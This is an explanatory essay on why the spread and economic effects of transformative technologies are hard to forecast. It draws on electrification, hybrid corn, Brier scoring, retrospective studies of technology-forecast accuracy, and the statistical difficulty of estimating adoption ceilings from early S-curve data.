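# Why the spread of transformative technology is hard to forecast, and how attention and leading indicators help to spot it early

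## What a forecast of technological change has to predict

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of diffusion of a useful machine, material or method. People have made such forecasts for more than a century, but forecasting became a discipline only after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed such technologies for the Army Air Forces in *Toward New Horizons*. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the Air Force, later developed a method of collecting experts' forecasts by repeated questionnaire, and private companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. This history also comes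 from the 2010 report.

That definition covers whether anybody will invent a technology, how fast its performance and cost will improve, and how broadly and deeply it will be adopted. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use the technology at all, and depth is how much of their activity depends on it. The definition leaves out the economic effect, which is often what governments and investors most want to know. A forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so nobody can check a prediction such as "electricity will change industry" until the forecaster says which of them it concerns.

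### Electric power, 1831 to 1929

For electric power, the answers are decades apart. According to the encyclopedia article *Use of Electric Power Becomes Widespread*, Michael Faraday had discovered electric induction by 1831, and the invention was complete by 1832, when Hippolyte Pixii built the first dynamo, a machine that generates current.

The dynamo was still a long way from being useful to a factory. Inventors improved it in the 1860s and 1870s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that Thomas Edison was the first to sell electric power as a commodity, in 1882, and that electricity first drove factory machinery probably in 1883. Before 1885 the available motors usually delivered less than one horsepower. By 1891 engineers had compared the costs thoroughly and found that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for plants that needed little power, while steam remained cheaper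 for plants that needed a lot.

Adoption came later still. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and 3 percent of homes had electric lighting. Both shares reached half roughly two decades later. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) puts the electric share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

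The economic effect appeared last. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, the ratio of output to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. The gain came late partly because firms first had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor. Devine gives a smaller jump in the growth of output per hour of work, from 1.3 percent a year before 1919 to 3.1 percent after, but his later period runs to 1953 and so averages the boom of the 1920s with slower decades.

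How much electricity contributed to the boom is debatable. David and Wright attribute part of the boom to a change in the labour market when mass immigration from Europe ended. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Comparing factories within a region helps to isolate the effect of electricity, because they all face much the same labour market. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Average wages also rose, while labour's share of income fell. A forecaster therefore has to specify which of these economic effects to predict.

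The productivity boom came almost ninety years after Pixii's dynamo and a little under forty years after Edison first sold power.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, which means that many industries use it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who formulated the idea in 1995, stressed the last property. For example, electric motors cut energy bills, but they also let engineers design better factories. Other economists have since listed such technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet. David and Wright worried that the concept was being applied to too many technologies, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Their worry seems fair, and it is a reason to use a stricter term, "transformative technology", for one that changes how a whole economy or society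 works. We can be sure of such a change only after it has happened, whereas wide use and steady improvement are visible much earlier.

Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses the same problem, but faster. The best AI models' test scores have risen markedly within single years. Use is spreading more slowly, and a firm that counts as a user may rely on AI for very little of its work. Effects on productivity and profits have been slower still to appear in the statistics. People who follow the tests and people who follow the national accounts can therefore expect opposite things even if both read their data correctly, and governments and firms have to decide on rules and investments before the disagreement is resolved. David and Wright drew the parallel between the dynamo and the computer in 1999 and saw signs of faster productivity growth ahead. However, electricity is only one precedent, and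 it can't show how long AI's effects will take to appear.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries over time. In *Hybrid Corn*, a classic economic study of diffusion, Griliches (1957) examined American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn, which is bred by crossing genetically unlike plants and yields more than the open-pollinated corn they had grown before. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed over time in each state and district. This curve is S-shaped, with growth that accelerates, then slows and levels off. He could then describe the differences between areas with three numbers: the date at which use began (the origin), the speed of the spread (the slope) and the level at which it flattened (the ceiling).

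*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), published in *Science*, explains the slope in terms of years. An area with a slope of 1.00 goes from 12 to 88 percent hybrid seed in four years, while one with a slope of 0.5 takes eight. The table shows adoption in an imaginary district with a slope of 1.00 and a ceiling of 100 percent, starting from the year in which hybrids cover 2 percent of the acreage.

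| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of acreage (%) | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| Gain on the year before (points) | – | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Hybrid seed covers one acre in twenty in year 1 and nearly nine in ten five years later. Its share of acreage rises by 10 percentage points in the first two years and by 38 in the next two. Growth is fastest when the share reaches 50 percent, the inflection point, and slows after that.

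The real districts adopted hybrid corn at very different times. The breeding method went back at least to 1918, but hybrids came into substantial commercial use only in the early 1930s. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10 percent of their acreage by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that mark only after 1948. Griliches showed that southern farmers had little to adopt for many years, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed producers had gone first to the areas where they could sell the most.

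Profit also explained much of the variation in slopes and ceilings. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older corn almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on good land, and farmers there switched faster. By 1959 hybrid use was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt. It had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were so low and unreliable that hybrid seed was often unprofitable.

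The fitted curves do not fully explain adoption. Areas with poor corn were mostly areas with poor people, and Griliches conceded that it was very difficult to tell which of the two had slowed adoption. He did point to the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers were not especially poor. He later noted that time in the logistic curve is "essentially exogenous". The curve rises as years pass, and the reasons for the rise have to come from outside it.

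Hybrid corn also illustrates the difference between breadth and depth of adoption. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted his whole acreage with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. The share of farmers who had tried the seed would therefore have been much higher than the share of land planted with it, and a forecaster who confused the two would have misjudged how far adoption had progressed.

Sociologists had studied the same farmers to learn who adopts first. Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist, drew this work together in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) and grouped adopters by how early they adopt. *US and UK Consumer Adoption of Cultivated Meat*, a market study that applies his scheme, gives the usual group sizes: innovators are 2.5 percent of the population, early adopters 13.5 percent, the early majority 34 percent, the late majority 34 percent and laggards 16 percent. The cumulative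 shares are 2.5, 16, 50, 84 and 100 percent, which again form an S-curve.

The percentages follow from an assumption rather than from evidence about people. Rogers assumed that the time people take to adopt follows a bell curve and cut the curve at fixed distances from the average, so each group contains the same share of adopters for every innovation. No one can confidently sort people into the groups until the average date of adoption is known, and by then there is little left to forecast. The scheme is more useful as an account of motives. According to a summary of this research in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, early adopters respond to novelty, while the majority imitate and wait until enough others have adopted. If that is right, enthusiasm among the first few percent is weak evidence of what everyone else will do.

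### Leading indicators and attention

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to move before the outcome being forecast. The hybrid corn study contains a good example. Griliches estimated seed producers' cost of entering an area from the earliest date at which they had entered any neighbouring area. Together with the density of the local market, that date largely explained when hybrids arrived. A farmer at the time could have used the same indicator by watching the next district. However, the right measurement is much easier to pick out in hindsight, and some signs that seem to point to a large change turn out to be false alarms.

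An indicator also helps only the people who look at it. In forecasting, attention means the limited time and thought that a person or organisation gives to one source of information rather than another. According to David, farsighted engineers around 1900 already expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes. An observer who looked only at economic data could have replied that dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The engineers were right about the direction of change, but for the next two decades the statistics would have been the better guide to its effect on productivity.

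### Scoring a probability forecast

Since nobody can be certain about such things, a careful forecaster gives probabilities, and then some way of marking them is necessary. Meteorologists met the problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now bears his name is the average squared error. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula, which written out in full is:

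$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{(f_1-o_1)^2+(f_2-o_2)^2+\dots+(f_N-o_N)^2}{N}$$

Here $f_1$ is the probability the forecaster gave the first event, and $o_1$ is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it did not. The other terms do the same for the remaining events, of which there are $N$ in all. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Somebody who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

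Imagine two forecasters in 1900 who face four questions about American manufacturing:

- Will electric motors provide more than half of factory drive by 1920?
- Will they provide more than three quarters by 1929?
- Will total factor productivity grow faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s?
- Will it grow by more than 2 percent a year between 1900 and 1919?

On the figures above, the answer is yes to the first three questions and no to the last. Suppose an enthusiast for electricity gives all four a 95 percent chance of yes. Her penalty is 0.0025 for each of the three hits and 0.9025 for the miss, an average of 0.2275. A more cautious colleague gives all four 75 percent. His penalty is 0.0625 for each hit and 0.5625 for the miss, an average of 0.1875. He does better, although both leaned the same way on every question, because the penalty for her one confident mistake is larger than his four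 penalties combined.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to state their real beliefs. If a forecaster believes an event is 75 percent likely and says so, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or 0.1875. If she exaggerates to 95 percent, her expected score rises to 0.2275, which is worse. Any other departure from her real belief also worsens it. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Kolassa, who writes on forecasting methods, notes that one typically averages such scores over many forecasts, since luck can decide a single one.

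Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 75 percent chance, about three in four of them happen. The cautious forecaster of 1900 meets that standard exactly and the enthusiast was overconfident, but four events are far too few to judge either of them. Calibration is only part of skill. The cautious forecaster gave every question the same probability, which gave no indication of which one would fail. A forecaster who had separated adoption from economic effect might have put 90 percent on the first three questions and 20 percent on the last, and would have scored 0.0175.

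The National Research Council committee held that a forecast need not be accurate to be valuable, and that the better test is whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That purpose is hard to dispute, but the test is difficult to apply because nobody observes the decisions people would otherwise have made. A Brier score can be calculated from just the forecast and the outcome, but the question must have a date and a threshold, which "will this technology transform the economy?" lacks. It also takes a good number of such questions for the score to be informative. The four questions about electricity all depend on one technology, so they are closer to a single trial than to four. Large technological changes are rare, so a forecaster's record has to come mostly from smaller questions, and it is uncertain how far skill at those carries over to the large changes.

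## How accurate past technology forecasts have been

Famous wrong predictions are a poor guide to how well people forecast technology, because writers pick them for being wrong. The economist Nathan Rosenberg liked to cite several, including the refusal of Western Union, the telegraph company, to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000 (*Lack of imagination can stifle progress*). A publisher of forecasts has reason to pick the ones it got right. Kiplinger's *Our Greatest Tech Forecasts of the Last 90 Years* includes a January 1993 forecast that cable television would carry up to 500 channels by 1995.

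Lists of successful or failed predictions don't show how many predictions they were drawn from. Suppose two forecasters each make 200 predictions, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Both have at least twenty hits and twenty misses, so either record could supply an impressive list or an embarrassing one. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments for and against the feasibility of long-range forecasting rest on selected examples like these. A few researchers have taken the better approach of scoring every forecast in a whole set that can be checked.

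### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from a range of scientific fields rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, and a 5 a prediction that the judge found baffling. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

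Albright reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50 percent. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

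Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their list is open to interpretation. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He reasons that they gave some innovations on a second, "less likely" list odds as good as five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have considered those on the main list even more likely. If we assign 90 percent to each of the 100 items and count 45 as correct, the Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50 percent to every item.

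Every error on Kahn and Wiener's list is an overestimate because they listed only things they expected to arrive. The score leaves out technologies that arrived but that they hadn't thought of.

### Forecasts scored by method and horizon

The largest effort to score technology forecasts began with the United States Department of Defense, which wanted to know which forecasting methods to trust. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports on the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span, measured from the date it was made to the predicted year, on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

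By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, according to a summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and that events came early about as often as they came late. Experts' forecasts most often came true eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date.

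Carie Mullins, a member of the team, extended the work in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that she collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

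Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts only. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 predictions, each made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents, nearly all published between 1964 and 1990. The predictions covered technology, population, the economy, energy and natural resources. By the 30 percent rule, 152 of them (35 percent) succeeded, including 47 of the 128 about technology (37 percent).

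The table gives her results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare, after she removed twelve extreme cases. The timing error is the average number of years between the predicted and actual dates, counting only events that happened.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time (%) | Happened at all (%) | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49 | 67 | 5.4 |
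| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42 | 69 | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 38 | 59 | 5.0 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31 | 50 | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17 | 33 | 10.1 |

Expert opinion did worst on every measure, including whether the event happened at all, the measure on which Fye and colleagues had found experts strongest. However, nearly all the expert forecasts in this sample came from one document, a 1964 survey by the RAND Corporation. Half of the quantitative forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The gap between 49 and 17 percent therefore reflects differences in subject and source as well as method. Two NASA reports on space technology allow a fairer comparison. In the report that used quantitative trends, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, compared with 15 of 37 in the report that used qualitative trends. Quantitative trends still did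 better, but this is a small sample from one agency.

Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21 percent of the time. Her figures support this for four of the five methods in the table, which clearly exceeded 21 percent, but not for expert opinion, which scored 17 percent. She tested whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and although expert opinion was not, that doesn't show it was better.

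She also found no overall tendency to predict too early or too late, but this covers only the 236 events that had happened. Another 187 had not, so their timing errors can't be calculated. A technology that still has not arrived was forecast too early by an unknown number of years, so leaving it out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were. This can matter a lot, as the expert forecasts show. Two thirds of the events the experts predicted had not happened, and the rest happened on average about six years sooner than predicted. Counting only the events that happened would therefore make the experts look too cautious.

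The success rate in this study barely changed with the length of the forecast: 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty and 36 percent beyond twenty. That seems to contradict the drop to 14 percent in the earlier work, though the mix of subjects may explain part of the difference. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. Longer forecasts could be less precise and still count as successes, because the 30 percent rule allows an error of three years either way at ten years and nine years at thirty.

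### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

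The 76 percent and 14 percent figures don't show that soldiers forecast better than everybody else, because they are based on different standards. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use by 2020, however early it had appeared. Suppose a forecast made in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020. If the weapon arrived in 2005, the forecast would be entirely true by their standard but would fail the 30 percent rule, which accepts only mid-2012 to mid-2027. If it arrived in 2025, the forecast would fail their standard but pass the 30 percent rule. Kott and Perconti deliberately chose a standard that a technology could meet long before it was adopted, because armies often put off buying new equipment until they need it. Their 76 percent therefore measures whether technologies existed,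 not how widely they were used.

The comparison between fields is more informative, since the same judges applied the same standard throughout. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The probability of a gap this large by chance alone (the p-value) is 0.004, though the evidence weakens to 0.035 if statements rated exactly half true count as failures.

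### Solar power and the opposite errors

Solar power is a well-known case of forecasters underestimating growth. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, regularly publishes solar projections. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the successive projections against actual growth. *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, in strategy+business, reports that the projections look like steady lines and fell seriously short for 15 years running.

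The yearly correction did not cure the error, which can happen when forecasters update the starting level but not the assumed growth rate. Suppose a country installs 10 units of solar capacity this year and annual installations grow by 25 percent a year, while its forecaster always assumes they will stay at their current level. The forecaster predicts 10 units for five years ahead, but the country installs 31 that year. Two years after the first forecast, the forecaster starts again from the correct level, now 16, and five years later the country installs 48. Each forecast is only about a third of the actual figure.

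This is a serious failure for an agency with good data. But the forecasts apparently shared much the same assumption, so they count as little more than one error. People also remember the chart because its misses are so striking, so it shares, to a lesser degree, the Western Union story's weakness as a guide to how accurate forecasts usually are.

Overestimates are just as easy to find. Kahn and Wiener's list has cheap ground-based missile defence, hibernation and nuclear mining near the bottom. New Space Economy cites a 2002 review of American energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980, which found that forecasters often failed to allow for surprises such as the efficiency gains that followed the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Leaving out such gains makes a forecast of energy demand too high. So it is no safer to assume that experts underestimate new technology than to assume that they overestimate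 it.

### Limits of the scoring studies

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from such records how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts. His main finding was that he could learn very little from them, and the reasons apply to all the studies above.

Vague wording is the most basic problem. A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The judge has to choose a meaning while already knowing about the internet, and that knowledge very likely influences the choice at least sometimes. Knowing the past can also make a judge doubt the literal reading of a forecast. In 1964, RAND forecast that the military would have a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984. The bazooka had existed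 since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they had probably misunderstood the forecast.

Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. Mullins found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could verify only 57 percent of them. Open Philanthropy had selected the documents partly for their analytical rigour, so they were not a random sample. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague or too sensitive. They also changed "it is possible that X" to "X will be available", so the original forecasters may have been more careful than the scored statements suggest.

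Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. It is also hard to tell how difficult their forecasts were. "World population will grow" and "doctors will put people into hibernation" each count as one forecast, though the first was a much safer prediction. Ordinary people's guesses from the same year would make a good baseline, but hardly anyone recorded them, and Muehlhauser did not find Mullins's 21 percent a convincing substitute. Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work.

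The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his studies of political experts by setting precise questions in advance and asking for probabilities. But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and the questions were about topics such as elections and defence spending. Muehlhauser knew of no study without serious faults that scored a large and varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

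### Errors that recur

The best-supported finding is that forecasts about computing and information have been more accurate than forecasts about other fields. Albright found this in a list of forecasts from 1967, Fye and colleagues in forecasts collected for the Defense Department, and Kott and Perconti in military writing of the 1990s. The three studies used different judges and different rules. Albright thought that steady gains in capability and falling costs had made computing easier to predict. This is plausible, but none of the studies was designed to test it, and Kott and Perconti considered the reasons far from obvious.

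Timing errors are consistently large, averaging five to ten years in Mullins's long-range sample even among events that happened. Forecasts can be too early or too late, so a forecaster can't correct them by always adding or subtracting a few years. Forecasts based on data have usually done better than those based on opinion, but the solar projections show that they too can fail repeatedly when they assume the wrong growth.

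There is also some evidence that the consequences of a technology are harder to foresee than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions of technological change. Only 17 of Mullins's 91 economic forecasts succeeded, which is consistent with this, but most of them were not about the effects of technology, and more than half came from scenario exercises, one of the weaker methods. Wise also found that expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy, and that general technical expertise made very little.

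## Why early adoption data do not show where adoption will end

Forecasts of a technology's final level of adoption can be several times too low or too high when they are based on the first few years of data. Adoption tends to follow an S-curve, so a forecaster can fit one to the figures so far and read off the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops growing. The fitted curve usually passes close to every point, but a close fit to early data doesn't show that the ceiling is right. This applies to AI as much as to any other technology.

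### Two ceilings with the same start

The logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn is the solution of this equation:

$$y' = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

Here $y$ is the share of people or firms that have adopted, $y'$ is how fast that share is growing, and $L$ is the ceiling. The constant $k$ is the growth rate at the start, which corresponds to Griliches's slope. While $y$ is small compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows almost exponentially. The bracket falls to one half at the inflection point, when adoption is halfway to the ceiling. At the ceiling the bracket is zero and growth stops.

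Suppose 1 percent of firms use a technology today and $k$ is 0.5 a year. The table shows adoption if the ceiling is 20 percent of firms and if it is 80 percent.

| Years from now | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption with a ceiling of 20% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Adoption with a ceiling of 80% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 16.2 | 32.7 | 52.2 |

After two years, adoption of the two technologies differs by less than 0.2 percentage points, though after ten years one is a niche product and the other is in more than half of all firms. A survey of 1,000 firms could not reliably distinguish them in year two or year four, because its margin of error is about 1 point at the year-two level of adoption and about 1.5 points at the year-four level. The gap is clear by year six, but by then the technology with the lower ceiling has reached its inflection point.

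Forecasting is harder than the table suggests, because both curves have the same $k$, whereas a forecaster has to estimate $k` as well as the ceiling from a few early figures. If the technology with the 20 percent ceiling has a $k$ of 0.57 instead, its adoption is 2.8 percent after two years and 6.8 percent after four, almost exactly the same as for the technology with the higher ceiling. After ten years it is still below 19 percent. Fast growth towards a low ceiling is therefore hard to distinguish at first from slower growth towards a high one. Statisticians call this an identification problem: very different values of the unknowns fit the data about equally well.

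### Growth and damping

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) splits the logistic equation into a growth term, $ky$, and a damping term, $1 - y/L$. Early data contain a lot of information about growth but very little about damping. When 2 percent of firms have adopted, damping reduces growth by 2.5 percent if the ceiling is 80 percent, and by 10 percent if the ceiling is 20 percent. The forecaster has to detect that difference in noisy figures without knowing $k$ in advance. After the inflection point, new data are much more useful for estimating the ceiling than for estimating the initial growth rate.

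In principle a perfect measurement would solve this. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the growth rate and the date of the inflection point), so three exact observations determine it completely. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance that the damping is logistic. They consider a technology that grows at its full rate until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then begins to slow:

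$$y' = k\,\min\left(1,\; 2-\frac{2y}{L}\right)y$$

With the numbers used above, adoption now follows exactly the same path from 1 to 10 percent under either ceiling, and takes about 4.6 years to do so. No survey during those years could show which ceiling applies, even if it covered every firm and made no mistakes.

That equation is artificial, but something similar can happen whenever early adopters differ from later ones. Early figures come only from the groups that Rogers called innovators and early adopters, so if the majority behaves differently, those figures contain no information about when growth will slow or where it will stop. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this by simulating an epidemic in a population made up of a small group (10 percent) and a large one (90 percent). In one version, 80 percent of the large group is immune. In the other, nobody in it is immune, but its members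 take ten days to become infectious. The case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge strongly.

These examples show that early data can fail to reveal the ceiling, but they don't show that this is usual. Sandberg and colleagues also give real forecasts that went wrong. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used logistic and machine-learning methods to predict a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By 2021 the count was at least ten times as high, though later waves and policy failures account for some of that error. Forecasts of "peak oil" have repeatedly put the peak of world production close to the date of the forecast, but production kept rising. Not all of these forecasts came from fitted S-curves.

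As in the oil forecasts, a curve fitted before the inflection point tends to place that point near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same mistake, since the inflection point is at half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, except where growth meets strong resistance from the beginning, in which case the estimate is more likely to be too high.

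Their main remedy is to bring in knowledge from outside the data. To test this, they generated five noisy observations from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all from before the inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test makes both versions look more accurate than they are, because it allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer.

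Knowing the ceiling itself would help more. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an informal version of the same argument, notes that a disease cannot infect more people than there are, and suggests that a forecaster who knows the ceiling should draw a pure exponential and then estimate how far the real curve will lag behind it. For technology the obvious ceiling is 100 percent of the population, but that can be far too high, as it was for hybrid corn on the western edge of the Corn Belt. A forecaster there would have needed to know about yields, which adoption figures do not include.

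A more flexible method does not solve the problem either. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), which tries neural networks as an alternative, notes that S-curve fits are most uncertain early in a technology's life, when forecasts are most useful. Sandberg and colleagues expect a neural network to have much the same problem unless it has a vast amount of data, because it must estimate the same unknowns from the same short series.

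### The Bass model

A logistic curve cannot explain how adoption begins, because a technology with no users would never gain any. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, added people who adopt without being prompted by others. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the model and its extensions, give it in this form:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (1-F)(p+qF)$$

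In the Bass model, $F$ is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The number of adopters to date is therefore $mF$, where $m$ is the market size, or the eventual number of adopters. The coefficient $p$ measures innovation, the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do, and $q$ measures imitation, which grows with the number of existing users. If $p$ is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, with $q$ in place of $k$ and $m$ in place of $L$.

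Sales peak at time $(\ln q - \ln p)/(p+q)$. For a product with a market of 1 million people, a $p$ of 0.02 and a $q$ of 0.4, sales peak after about seven years, when 475,000 people have bought it. A manufacturer deciding in year two how large a factory to build would like to know both figures.

Some algebra shows why that is difficult. If $S$ is the number of buyers so far, the equation gives

$$\text{sales per year} = pm + (q-p)S - \frac{q}{m}S^2$$

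Early sales give a fair idea of $pm$ and $q-p$, but many market sizes fit those two numbers. A market of 2 million with a $p$ of 0.01 and a $q$ of 0.39 has the same $pm$ (20,000) and the same $q-p$ (0.38) as the product above. The sales equations for the two products differ only in the last term, which is tiny while $S$ is small. When 50,000 people have bought, sales are running at 38,000 a year in the smaller market and about 38,500 in the larger one, a difference that a spell of bad weather could easily hide.

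In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations and re-estimated it as they added later observations. With each 10 percent rise in the observed number of adopters, the estimated market size, which is the model's forecast of total adoption, rose by roughly 5 percent and the imitation coefficient fell by 10 percent.

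Van den Bulte and Lilien found shifts of about the same size in data simulated from the Bass model itself, so the shifts can occur even without a flaw in the model, such as ignoring population growth. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated market size could be 20 percent too low and the imitation coefficient 30 percent too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, there were fewer observations, or adoption was further from its ceiling. When they fitted a more flexible version of the model to six innovations, the estimates varied more, because the same data had to determine more unknowns.

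The direction of the drift is less certain than these results suggest. A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found opposite patterns depending on the skew of the true adoption curve.

### How low the estimates are at 5 percent

Most long-range forecasters would accept an error of 20 percent, but errors are far larger when the estimate is made much earlier on the curve. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated logistic adoption with a known ceiling, a $k$ of 0.3 and random disturbances of about 10 percent in the early figures. He then estimated the ceiling from 50 yearly observations, leaving out all later ones.

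His method relies on $\ln\big(y/(L-y)\big)$ rising in a straight line over time when the ceiling $L$ is correct. The computer tries different values of $L$ and keeps the one that leaves the smallest deviations from a line. The simulated data fit this assumption perfectly, so any bias had to come from the shortage of information.

Wagenvoort ran 10,000 simulations for each stage of adoption. When adoption had reached 5 percent of its true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 of the true value, and half of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55. If the true ceiling were 80 percent of firms, a forecaster at this stage would see 4 percent adoption and typically predict a ceiling of about 32 percent. That is still eight times the current level, so fitted ceilings do not always stay as close to current adoption as Sandberg and colleagues observed. The estimates typically put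 the inflection point seven years away when it was actually ten. The downward bias lasted until adoption reached 30 to 40 percent of the ceiling. More observations from the same early period made the estimates less scattered but could not supply the missing information about the ceiling.

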